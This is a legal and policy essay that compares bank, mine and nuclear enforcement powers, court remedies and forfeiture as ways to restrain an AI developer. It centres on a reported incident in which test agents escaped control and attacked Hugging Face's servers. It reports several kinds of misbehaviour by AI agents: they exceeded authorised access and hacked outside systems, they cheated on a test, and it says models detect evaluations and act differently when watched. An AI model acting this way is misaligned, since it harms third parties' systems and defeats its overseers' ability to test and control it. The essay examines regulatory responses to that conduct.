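Tangible equity is roughly what the shareholders would have left if the bank sold its assets and paid its debts, ignoring intangible assets such as goodwill. A bank with $100 billion of assets and $98.5 billion of debts has a ratio of 1.5%, so a 1.5% fall in the value of its assets would leave the shareholders with nothing. Once the ratio is this low, the regulator can act without proving that the managers did anything wrong. Under 12 U.S.C. 1831o, it must appoint a receiver or a conservator (a temporary manager) within 90 days, unless it and the FDIC agree that something else would work better.

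A bank's conduct can also lead to receivership. The grounds in 12 U.S.C. 1821 include hiding records from examiners and wilfully violating a final order to stop a practice. The bank can sue to reverse the takeover only after it happens, and must do so within 30 days.

Receivership is the closest of the powers covered here to confiscation. However, the shareholders of a nearly insolvent bank have little left to lose, and the government's own insurance fund is at stake. A recklessly led AI developer might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and the government does not insure its customers.

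### Mines

Under the Mine Act of 1977, a federal inspector can stop work immediately with a withdrawal order. The operator must then get everyone out of the affected area except the people needed to fix the problem.

Section 107(a) covers imminent danger, meaning a condition that could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously hurt someone before anyone can correct it. The operator need not have broken a rule or been careless, so a sudden release of gas is enough.

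Section 104(d) covers a mine operator's "unwarrantable failure" to follow a safety standard. In Emery Mining (1987), the commission that hears mine-safety disputes defined this as aggravated conduct, worse than ordinary negligence. It includes reckless disregard, indifference and a serious lack of reasonable care, so the threshold is somewhat lower than recklessness.

Penalties for mine operators escalate with repeated violations. If an inspector finds a hazardous build-up of coal dust that a foreman has been reporting for a week, the operator gets a citation but can keep working while it cleans up. If an inspector finds another unwarrantable failure within 90 days, the operator must withdraw its miners from the area. After that, every similar violation brings another withdrawal order until an inspection of the mine finds no similar violations.

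Section 104(e) applies to mines with a pattern of violations that could contribute significantly to a hazard. Once the agency has notified the operator of the pattern, any further such violation within 90 days triggers a withdrawal order, even if managers were not at fault for it. These rules stop applying after 90 days without such a violation, or when an inspection of the whole mine finds none.

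All these orders take effect immediately, and the operator has 30 days to contest them. The Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement for surface mines in Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining (1981).

Temporary stoppages do not always reform a bad operator. Inspectors issued 48 withdrawal orders at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia in 2009, but each order lapsed once the operator fixed the particular problem. In April 2010, an explosion there killed 29 miners. The agency could have escalated to the pattern rule, but a computer error had kept the mine off the list of candidates. An AI regulator that stopped one unsafe test at a time could have the same problem with a developer that fixed each fault and otherwise carried on as before.

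### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and can change, suspend or revoke a licence by order under 10 CFR 2.202. The company can normally demand a hearing before the order takes effect. But the NRC can make an order effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if the violation was wilful. The company can then immediately ask the NRC to set aside the order's immediate effect because the order rests on mere suspicion or error.

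The NRC used its power to issue immediate orders at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania power station run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. On 24 March 1987 the NRC's regional office received information that control-room operators were sleeping on duty (NRC, *Information Notice No. 87-21*, 1987). *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* (Los Angeles Times) reported that the night shift had been doing so for at least five months. An NRC official testified that a shift superintendent had once been asleep at the same time as three of the four operators (Los Angeles Times, *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*). *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) told the commissioners that operators had also sometimes left the control-room area unattended.

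The NRC said in February 1988 that the inattention was pervasive and that both shift supervisors and operations department managers knew about it (NRC, 1988). NRC staff also told the commissioners that managers kept responding inadequately to problems the NRC had already identified.

On 31 March, a week after the tip, the NRC ordered the company to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours and to keep Unit 2, which was already down for refuelling, out of operation. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) explains that the agency no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely. The NRC could act before an accident because the managers' conduct was evidence of the danger.

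The company took just over two years to get permission to restart. Its first response to the order did not acknowledge how deep the problems went, according to a later NRC performance assessment. In October 1987 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body, found that the company had done little to hold corporate managers accountable, according to the campaign group TMIA. After what the NRC called "considerable prodding", the company submitted a fuller plan in April 1988. It brought in new managers, strengthened internal oversight and reorganised so that senior executives paid closer attention to its reactors. Smaller changes included a new shift rotation and less comfortable chairs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989).

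In April 1989 the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to lift the order. The company still had to complete a checklist over several months, with inspectors monitoring, before it could run the plant at full power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

The NRC also proposed a record $1.25 million fine for the company and fines of $500 to $1,000 for each of 33 operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. The company's fine was small compared with the cost of the closure. At an assumed 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, a plant generating a million kilowatts sells $1.25 million of electricity in under two days. The company could not restart the plant until the NRC was satisfied, which gave it a much stronger reason to change its management than the fine did.

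That left a lot to the NRC's discretion. In *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, the Union of Concerned Scientists contrasts the 1987 shutdown with the agency's milder response to sleeping at Peach Bottom in 2007 and finds no apparent reason for the difference. One possible reason is that the sleepers in 2007 were security guards, who do not operate the reactor. An AI developer facing closure under an equally open-ended standard would still worry about it being applied inconsistently.

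### What the government takes

| Power | Trigger | What the business or manager loses | When a hearing is available | How the loss ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of a banker | Conduct, plus actual or threatened harm or personal gain | The banker's office | 30–60 days after notice; earlier court review of a suspension | The regulator consents to the banker's return |
| Bank receivership | Mainly danger (too little capital), sometimes conduct | Control of the whole business and its property | After the takeover, if the bank sues within 30 days | Rarely, unless a court reverses the takeover |
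| Mine order for imminent danger | Danger | Work in the affected area | After the order; the operator has 30 days to contest it | An inspector finds that the danger has gone |
| Mine order for unwarrantable failure | Conduct | Work in the affected area | After the order; the operator has 30 days to contest it | The operator fixes the violation |
| Mine order for a pattern of violations | A record of hazardous violations | Work in the affected area | After the order; the operator has 30 days to contest it | The operator fixes the violation |
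| Immediate reactor order | Danger or wilful conduct | Permission to operate | After the order, with an early challenge to its immediate effect | The company satisfies the NRC |

Only receivership puts the property in the government's hands, and a shortage of capital is what usually triggers it. The Atomic Energy Act does let the NRC enter and operate a reactor in extreme cases, but the government must pay just compensation for using it, so even there the law does not treat taking possession as a punishment for the owner.

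For AI, the closest equivalents would be an order removing executives and an order suspending training or hacking tests until the developer showed it could run them safely. Neither would require the government to own any chips. Removing executives suits cases where they are the problem, while a suspension also works if nobody yet knows how to make the model safe.

### Robinson's case for nuclear-style rules

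David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years, argued in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026 that AI developers should operate more like nuclear plants. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*.

Robinson objects to OpenAI's habit of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. This approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", he wrote, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). The failures get bigger as the models become more capable, so a method that was tolerable for a chatbot becomes unacceptable for agents that can attack other companies. He wants several layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's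 mistake cannot cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

Robinson blames the culture at OpenAI more than any missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He still thinks government regulation is necessary, as Josh Marshall reports in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*. A company can comply with a rule without changing its culture, but a regulator can also force changes in how the company is run. Philadelphia Electric had a bad culture too, and the NRC made it reorganise by refusing to let it restart its nuclear plant.

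Marshall agrees with him, and adds that it makes little difference to policy whether AI research is inherently dangerous or the companies are "just reckless and sloppy". That is plausible when deciding whether to stop a developer, but the cause does matter when deciding whether to let it start again. Replacing the managers may be enough if they caused the danger, but it would not remove a danger that comes from the technology.

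According to Constantin, OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. It had just shelved the launch of a model that failed its safety tests, which is some evidence for this claim. However, OpenAI wrote those tests and decided how to respond to the result. At Peach Bottom, by contrast, the NRC could reject the company's first assessment of its own problems, which was inadequate.

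The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan offers a broader alternative, though he was not replying to Robinson. He and Sayash Kapoor think AI is similar enough to earlier revolutionary technologies that society can deal with it in familiar ways, according to The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026). In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they favour making society resilient to accidents and misuse, and warn that restricting AI to a few developers would concentrate power and create single points of failure. Nuclear-style licensing could leave only a few developers, because small companies would struggle to afford it.

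Robinson is right that nuclear operators know a lot about preventing disasters, but they too learned some of it from accidents. They founded their safety institute in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

### How far the analogy holds

A nuclear regulator can suspend a reactor's licence, but no American developer needs a licence to train a model, so an AI regulator would have nothing to suspend. Mines are a better precedent because the Mine Act directly gives inspectors the power to order miners out, and that power does not depend on a licence. Congress could give an AI regulator the same kind of power without first creating a licensing system.

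Regulating management this way is hard without inspectors. Federal inspectors examine every underground mine in full at least four times a year and need no warrant. The NRC stations inspectors permanently at each operating nuclear plant, and examiners visit banks every year or so. Nobody has comparable access to AI developers. Japan Today reports that the White House has preferred self-regulation and that leading AI executives have promised internal controls and reviews by outside analysts. Analysts who need an invitation may see less than inspectors who can arrive unannounced at any hour.

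The older regulators also have dangers they can measure. When methane reaches 1.5% of the air where miners are working in an underground coal mine, the operator must get people out. That limit is well below the roughly 5% at which the gas can explode. AI has no accepted equivalent for the danger posed by a model. Robinson says that the industry has not even defined alignment, the goal of making AI respect human values, and that models are getting better at detecting tests and might behave differently afterwards.

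A regulator could still set standards for how developers work, just as the NRC could expect reactor operators to be awake without relying on a theory of reactor physics. An inspector could check whether a hacking test can reach the internet, whether the monitoring is switched on, and how long staff take to respond to an alert. Much of what went wrong at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack involved working practices like these.

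A long closure would probably hurt an AI developer more than it hurt Philadelphia Electric. The utility's reactors were still useful after 25 months, but a suspended developer would fall far behind rivals that kept adding compute. A closure of that length could destroy the company even if the government never took any of its machines.

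## What courts can already order: nuisance, forfeiture and dissolution

American courts can already order an AI developer to change or stop what it does, though it needs no licence to train a model. Federal prosecutors can ask a court to order the forfeiture of property used in a computer crime, and Delaware's attorney general can ask one to dissolve a company. Legislators designed none of these powers for AI, and most of them would not remove the developer's chips.

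| Route | Who can bring it | What they must prove | What the court can order | Effect on compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public nuisance in California | The attorney general, local government lawyers, or a private party with a special injury | A substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares | End the danger, or pay to remove it | Limits on how the developer uses it |
| Unfair competition in California | The same officials, or a private party who lost money or property | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice | Change the practice, repay money, or accept a court-appointed manager (a receiver) | Limits on use, or temporary control by the receiver |
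| Criminal forfeiture | Federal prosecutors | A computer crime, beyond reasonable doubt | Transfer property to the government | The convicted developer loses its own interest in the chips used |
| Civil forfeiture | The federal government | That the property is more likely than not forfeitable | Transfer property to the government | Possibly the chips themselves, unless an innocent party owns them |
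| Charter revocation in Delaware | Delaware's attorney general | Abuse or misuse of corporate powers | Dissolve the company | A liquidator gets whatever the developer owned |

### Nuisance and unfair competition in California

Under California law, a nuisance includes anything that harms health or obstructs the free use of property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. In People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna (1997), the state's Supreme Court added that the interference must be substantial and unreasonable. It upheld an order that barred alleged gang members from appearing together in public in one San Jose neighbourhood. Appearing together in public is normally legal, so a judge could presumably also ban a type of hacking test that no statute forbids.

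OpenAI could object that its agents wronged one company, Hugging Face, and that a private dispute is not a public nuisance. The California Attorney General anticipates this by arguing that the next escape could threaten almost anything that runs on a computer or uses the internet. To show that the danger is growing, the state also cites OpenAI's own research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, as Boone reports. Evidence of growing danger matters because abatement is meant to prevent future harm, and OpenAI will probably argue that it has already fixed the faults behind the July attack.

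The Unfair Competition Law gives California a second route, a deception claim that may be easier to prove than its claim about danger. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control that it admitted to investigators, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A judge could find that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards without deciding how dangerous its models are. However, the natural remedy for deception is to make OpenAI tell the truth, which it can do without giving up any computing power.

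A California judge can give OpenAI orders about machines in other states, because the company has its headquarters in San Francisco. If OpenAI disobeyed, the judge could hold it in contempt and fine it until it complied. The judge could not directly transfer ownership of chips in a Texas data centre.

### How far abatement can go

People v. ConAgra Grocery Products (2017) applied California's public nuisance law to companies that had sold lead paint for use in homes decades earlier. A trial court had ordered ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for making homes safe in ten cities and counties. An appeals court largely agreed, finding that the companies had promoted the paint for interiors despite actual knowledge of the hazard (Neltner, 2017, *Historic court decision on lead-based paint in California court of appeals*).

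The companies could be held liable even though no statute or regulation had declared the paint in people's homes unlawful, according to Justia's *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co* (2017). This ruling helps California against OpenAI, since few laws regulate how a developer tests its models. But the appeals court found too little evidence that the companies' promotion had caused the problem in homes built after 1950, and told the trial judge to recalculate the fund. The judge reduced it to $409 million, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

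By analogy, a court could make a developer pay to find and repair security holes that its agents had left in other companies' systems. Taking the developer's chips would go much further than the order in ConAgra, where the judge required companies to pay for removing a hazard and had no reason to seize a paint factory.

California judges can take equipment in some nuisance cases, but only because the legislature specifically authorised it. If a building is being used for prostitution, the Penal Code requires the court to order the removal and sale of furniture and other movable property used in the nuisance, and to close the building for a year. No similar provision mentions data centres. A judge relying on general powers would have to limit the order to what the danger requires. In Anderson v. Souza (1952), the California Supreme Court set aside a complete ban on a private airfield because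 restrictions on how it operated might have been enough. OpenAI could cite that case to argue for better-isolated tests instead of a halt to all training.

Nuisance claims against manufacturers have usually failed outside California. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *California Lead Paint Decision Opens Door for Expanded Public Nuisance Suits*, ConAgra was the first case in which a state appeals court upheld a nuisance decision against lead-paint makers for conduct decades earlier. Zeman (2017) notes in *Lead Paint As A Public Nuisance In California* that the ruling departed from those of appeals courts in every other jurisdiction that had considered the issue.

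Rhode Island's lead-paint case shows why those claims failed. A jury found three companies liable in 2006, but the state's Supreme Court threw the case out two years later in State v. Lead Industries Association. It held that a child's exposure to lead at home did not interfere with a right belonging to the public as a whole, such as the right to clean air or water, and that the companies no longer controlled the paint when it hurt anyone. Oklahoma's Supreme Court gave a similar reason in 2021 when it overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, saying the company had not controlled the drugs after selling them.

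The argument about control would help OpenAI much less in a case about its own tests. OpenAI was running the agents when they attacked Hugging Face and could have switched them off, whereas a paint maker cannot remove its paint from a stranger's house. The argument may be stronger for weights that OpenAI has published, because it cannot recall them. The argument about public rights would be more useful to OpenAI, at least until the state proves that OpenAI's agents endanger many more systems than those they have already entered.

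### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman

Florida attorney general James Uthmeier sued five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is mainly about ChatGPT, which Uthmeier alleges has encouraged suicide and violence, collected children's data without proper consent and made dangerous mistakes while OpenAI advertised it as safe. He wants to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". To support this, he claims, among other things, that Altman released GPT-4o, a 2024 model, without enough safety review and despite warnings from OpenAI's scientists.

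Recklessness comes up most directly in Florida's gross negligence claim. Uthmeier argues that OpenAI and Altman consciously disregarded the risk to people's lives or, failing that, should have known about it. Even if he proves conscious disregard, that claim leads to damages, perhaps including punitive damages, and not to the seizure of chips. He also seeks civil penalties for deceptive practices of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Florida counts a violation as wilful if the business should have known it was unfair or deceptive. If a court found one violation for each of a million Floridian users, the penalties could reach $10 billion, a little over 1% of OpenAI's valuation, which Uthmeier puts at $850 billion.

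Uthmeier has not asked for any compute, but the nuisance claim could in theory extend to the owner of a data centre in Florida. One of the state statutes he cites lets the state sue both whoever maintains a nuisance and the owner of the building or land where it exists, so a data-centre owner might have to answer for what its tenant did. However, legislators wrote that law for nuisances tied to a place, and Uthmeier's complaint is about a chatbot that people use everywhere.

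Florida's demands grew after the Hugging Face attack. On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). He cited that attack and others on the coding service RubyGems, US government websites and an Australian portal for medical statistics. In his view, OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

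Uthmeier also used Altman's support for slowing AI development against him, arguing in his motion that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". That isn't quite what Altman endorsed, since a chief executive can want a limit on every developer and still oppose one that binds only his company while its rivals continue.

The motion has a more technical weakness. A temporary injunction is supposed to protect the plaintiff until the court decides the claims in the lawsuit, and Florida's June complaint is mostly about harm to ChatGPT's users. The judge could require Florida to amend the complaint before citing runaway agents as a reason to restrict training. But an order could be unusually personal, because Florida wants it to cover Altman as well as OpenAI, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. It might still apply to him if he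 left to run another developer.

A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026), and the motion was still pending in mid-November (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026). Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, also reports that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards. This is hard to reconcile with California's account, in which the pause began three days before Florida's motion and ended on 1 October. Either way, a voluntary pause makes an emergency order look less urgent, even though OpenAI can end it at any time.

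Florida prosecutors opened a criminal investigation after reading the ChatGPT conversations of a man who killed two people at Florida State University in 2025, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The federal forfeiture law for computer crimes would not apply to a state conviction over a chatbot's advice.

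After Florida, eight other states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October, mostly alleging that it made false claims about safety and harmed children. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Iowa included a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that some of the states' demands would restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models respect human values. A judge would struggle to enforce such an order, because there is no accepted test for whether a model respects human values.

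A coalition of 15 states told OpenAI in a letter to stop its hacking tests, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The states also told OpenAI to preserve its records and protect employees who report wrongdoing. OpenAI can refuse to stop the tests until a judge orders it to, but destroying records after receiving the letter would be risky because a court could later punish it for doing so.

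### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). If the non-profits won, the developers could presumably keep running their existing models, but the chips they use for training would need another purpose. Research and training used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

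The non-profits rely on the Unfair Competition Law and identify five practices they consider unlawful. According to Bot Mutiny, these are letting AI systems improve themselves, building AI that generally matches or exceeds people, and releasing systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other computers or can escape control. Hacking is clearly illegal in ordinary circumstances. No statute yet bans trying to build superintelligence, so the non-profits will probably have to persuade a judge that doing so is unfair or a public nuisance.

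A private plaintiff also has to show that it lost money or property. The non-profits say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threats from these companies' models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The California Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss in California Medical Association v. Aetna (2023), as long as the organisation was pursuing an existing mission and did not spend the money on the lawsuit itself. These non-profits therefore have a plausible argument for standing, although the developers can still question what each of them spent and why.

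Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own executives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about one in four, Swenson reports. Such statements are excellent evidence that leaders knew of a risk, but weaker evidence that any one company's next model will cause a catastrophe. Courts normally want evidence of probable and fairly imminent harm before they stop a business. Amodei could also argue that the risk would be higher if Anthropic left the field to less careful developers.

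The developers' best defence may be that a judge should not decide whether the whole industry may build better AI. California courts can decline unfair-competition cases that would require them to settle complex economic policy or do a regulator's job, and this decision seems to involve both. California's own suit against OpenAI is easier for a court to handle because it concerns particular tests, safeguards and public statements.

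Another lawsuit accuses Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites CBS News. A court-ordered slowdown would spare companies that legal risk, because a developer obeying a judge has not made an agreement with its competitors.

### Forfeiture for computer crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, comes closer to the confiscation of compute than any of these lawsuits. Under 18 U.S.C. 1030(i), a court that sentences someone for breaking the Act must order them to forfeit any proceeds, along with their interest in any personal property, such as computers, that they used or intended to use to commit or help commit the offence.

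"Personal property" here means movable things, so it covers chips and servers but not the data centre building, unless the defendant bought the building with proceeds of the crime. The words "such person's interest" matter even more, because a convicted developer can lose chips it owns but only the lease on chips it rents.

Section 1030(j) is broader. It covers any personal property used in a violation, whoever owns it, and provides that no one can have a property right in it. This resembles civil forfeiture, in which the government sues the property itself and does not need to convict anyone. But subsection (j) opens with "For purposes of subsection (i)", so a court could read it as describing only what a convicted defendant may lose. In 2011 the Obama administration proposed adding explicit civil forfeiture to the Act, which suggests it was not satisfied with this wording.

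Federal law more clearly allows civil forfeiture of a computer crime's proceeds, under 18 U.S.C. 981. That would not help much in the Hugging Face case, because the agents were trying to cheat on a test and there is no public evidence that OpenAI made money from the attack.

### Whose intent counts when agents act on their own

Before any forfeiture, prosecutors would have to show that someone committed the crime. Section 1030(a)(5)(B) punishes a person who "recklessly causes damage", but only if the damage results from intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, so recklessness about the break-in itself is not enough.

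In 1988, Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread across the early internet and crashed many computers. He said he had not meant to cause damage, but in United States v. Morris (1991) an appeals court upheld his conviction under an earlier version of the law. He had intended the program to enter other people's computers, and the law did not require him to intend the harm. Much like an AI agent, the program acted without further instructions, but it was doing what he had built it to do.

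OpenAI's staff also told their agents to hack something, but the target was test software that OpenAI was entitled to attack. On the public evidence, nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers. According to METR, the agents recognised what they were doing, but the Act applies to a "person", which it defines to cover individuals, companies and any "legal or other entity". A prosecutor could argue that an AI agent is an "other entity", but in context the phrase almost certainly refers to organisations.

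Under federal law, someone who wilfully causes another to commit a criminal act is as guilty as if they had done it themselves (18 U.S.C. 2(b)). This would cover a manager who used AI agents to hack a rival, but not one who negligently let the agents escape.

Managers may not be guilty even if they knew an escape was likely. When Congress rewrote the Act in 1986, it replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in several places. The Senate committee explained that the access had to be the person's conscious objective. A manager who expects agents to escape but hopes they won't is culpable in the ordinary sense but lacks the intent this offence requires.

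The result would change if an employee noticed agents inside Hugging Face and told them to keep going. That employee would have intended the access, and the company could be guilty too if the employee was acting for its benefit. The case would be harder to prove if the employee only failed to stop the agents. Prosecutors would also need to prove damage, which the Act defines as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems. Running malicious code on 41 servers may well qualify. A different part of the Act covers copying private files, and it also requires intentional access.

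Forfeiture over the July attack is unlikely without new evidence about what OpenAI's staff wanted. The computer-crime law punishes reckless damage, but it does not cover the recklessness California alleges, which is starting a dangerous test without enough control over it.

### Safeguards for owners, and what they mean for rented chips

If prosecutors proved an offence and a court allowed civil forfeiture, 18 U.S.C. 983 would limit what the government could take. The government would have to prove that the property was more likely than not subject to forfeiture. For equipment used in a crime, it would also have to show a "substantial connection" between the equipment and the offence.

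That connection would probably cover only a small part of a large developer's fleet. Suppose that 700 attacking agents shared copies of a model, with ten agents to a copy and 50 chips for each copy:

700 ÷ 10 × 50 = 3,500 chips

Losing 3,500 chips would cut OpenAI's computing capacity by roughly 0.2%, since it had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. That would embarrass the company but not slow it down. The real number of chips lost could be several times higher or lower, but the government could not easily claim the machines that were answering ChatGPT users at the time.

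The provider that rents out the chips could then claim to be an innocent owner. Under section 983, an owner at the time of the offence keeps its property if it can prove that it did not know about the illegal conduct. An owner that found out is still protected if it then did everything that could reasonably be expected to stop the conduct, such as telling the police and trying to withdraw permission to use the property. A cloud company usually can't see what its customers' agents are doing, so it would have a good defence for the first attack. Its defence would be weaker if it learned that a customer's agents were attacking people and kept renting that customer the same machines without asking questions.

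The definition of an owner includes someone with a lease, a mortgage or a recorded security interest, so a bank that lent money for the chips could protect its loan. The developer's lease makes it an owner too, but it would lose that interest if it was the guilty party.

When guilty and innocent parties both have interests in the same property, the court can divide it, give it to the government and compensate the innocent party, or let the innocent party keep it subject to a government claim for the guilty party's share. For rented chips, the simplest solution is to leave them with the provider and transfer the rest of the developer's lease to the government. That lease may be worth little, because the government would have to pay the same rent to use the chips. It would be valuable mainly if market prices had risen since the developer signed.

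Owners can also ask for seized property back while the case continues. They must show, among other things, that losing it causes substantial hardship, such as preventing a business from functioning, and that the hardship outweighs the risk of the property disappearing. If officials refuse or do not respond within 15 days, the owner can go to court, which normally has 30 days to decide. A provider with thousands of idle chips and a loan to repay could make a strong case. A developer would find it harder, because the law bars early release of property that is likely to be used for more crimes. It also bars early release of evidence, although investigators could copy the drives and return the machines.

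Finally, section 983 lets an owner ask the court to reduce a forfeiture that is grossly disproportionate to the offence under the constitutional limit on excessive fines. At an assumed $25,000 each, 3,500 chips would cost $87.5 million, which is 175 times the basic maximum fine of $500,000 for a company convicted of a federal felony. That maximum can rise to twice the victim's loss or the offender's gain, but a forfeiture this large would invite a challenge, and the government would have to explain why the attack was so serious.

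Criminal forfeiture has its own protection for third parties. After a conviction, the provider can petition the court and show that it has a better right to the chips than the developer. This should be easy if the provider has valid title and an ordinary rental contract.

### Putting a developer under a receiver

A receiver is a neutral person whom a court appoints to hold or manage property. California's Unfair Competition Law expressly lets judges appoint one to prevent an unlawful practice. California asks for "other equitable relief" in the title of its complaint against OpenAI, which is broad enough to include a receiver, but the state's announced demands are for money and changes in conduct.

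A receiver could control compute without the government owning any of it. The receiver would take over the developer's existing rights, including its right to use rented chips. The receiver could then stop risky training, keep existing services running for customers and change the passwords to the servers that hold the model weights. The chip provider would keep its property and its rent, so receivership suits a developer that rents its machines much better than forfeiture does.

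Courts treat receivership as a drastic step and usually try ordinary orders first. In 2005 a federal judge, Thelton Henderson, decided to put medical care in California's prisons under a receiver after the state repeatedly failed to fix it. He found that a prisoner was dying needlessly every six or seven days on average. A developer that ignored an order to isolate its hacking tests, and then lost control of agents again, would give a judge a similar reason to stop relying on its managers.

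The practical difficulty is finding a qualified receiver. A receiver who sells a bankrupt hotel needs a broker and an accountant, but one who took over OpenAI would have to decide which training runs were safe. The receiver would depend on the engineers who had been managing those runs, and they could resign. A narrower appointment might work better, with the receiver controlling only the test clusters and the security team while the existing executives ran the rest.

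### Revoking a company's charter

A state that grants a corporation its charter can ask a court to revoke it. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, the attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to do this for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of corporate powers. The court can then appoint someone to wind up the company's affairs.

The statute does not mention recklessness, and one dangerous experiment would probably not be enough. In Craven v. Fifth Ward Republican Club (1958), the Court of Chancery indicated that continued serious crimes by a corporation's agents in the course of their duties could amount to misuse of its charter. Delaware would have a better case against a developer whose employees repeatedly broke the law and whose leaders let them continue. The Hugging Face attack would be hard to bring under this standard because it may not have involved a crime by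 a person, which also makes it hard to prosecute as hacking.

California has a similar power to dissolve corporations, but only those formed under its own law. It could challenge a Delaware company's right to do business in California, which would be serious for a company based in San Francisco but would not dissolve it. Officials are also reluctant to use these powers against large businesses. In 1998 activists petitioned California's attorney general, Dan Lungren, to revoke the charter of the oil company Unocal, citing its environmental and human rights record, but he refused within days.

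OpenAI's structure would further complicate dissolution. According to Florida's complaint, a subsidiary called OpenAI Holdings owns the core intellectual property, while another, OpenAI OpCo, runs the business. Dissolving the parent would give a liquidator its shares in those subsidiaries, but the subsidiaries would continue to exist and could keep using their computing power. Delaware's attorney general can separately ask a court to cancel a limited liability company for abusing its powers, but would need to pursue each relevant company.

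### OpenAI's promises to Delaware and California

The two states have a more specific power over OpenAI because it began as a charity. Attorneys general oversee charitable assets, so OpenAI had to settle their concerns before reorganising its business in October 2025. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection, and Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. In return, OpenAI accepted several safety conditions.

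The non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the for-profit OpenAI Group. When those directors decide safety and security matters, they must consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not the shareholders' profits. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can require safeguards, including stopping a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.

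These promises could make it easier to hold leaders responsible. An ordinary company's directors can say that they balanced safety against the cost of delay, but OpenAI's directors agreed not to weigh shareholders' profits in such decisions. An email showing that they approved an unsafe test to stay ahead of a competitor would therefore be evidence that they broke that commitment. The attorneys general could then ask a court to enforce the commitment, or cite the breach to support a claim that the Foundation was neglecting its charitable purpose.

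However, the committee's clearest power is over releases, and the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of unreleased OpenAI models. The committee could have demanded better isolation beforehand, but only if someone had told it about the problem. Neither state obtained the right to take over OpenAI's compute if the company broke its commitments, so they would still have to persuade a judge to order a halt or appoint a receiver.

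## What the US president and agencies can already order

A president can act against a company much faster than a court can. In June 2026, one letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models worldwide within hours. But a president needs legal authority for each order, and Congress wrote the relevant statutes mainly to supply the armed forces and counter foreign threats. Only some of these statutes apply to an American developer's computers.

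| Power | Trigger | What the government can compel | Does it reach a domestic developer's compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order (Defense Production Act) | National defence needs a product or service | The company serves the government first, for payment | Yes, if the government has a use for it |
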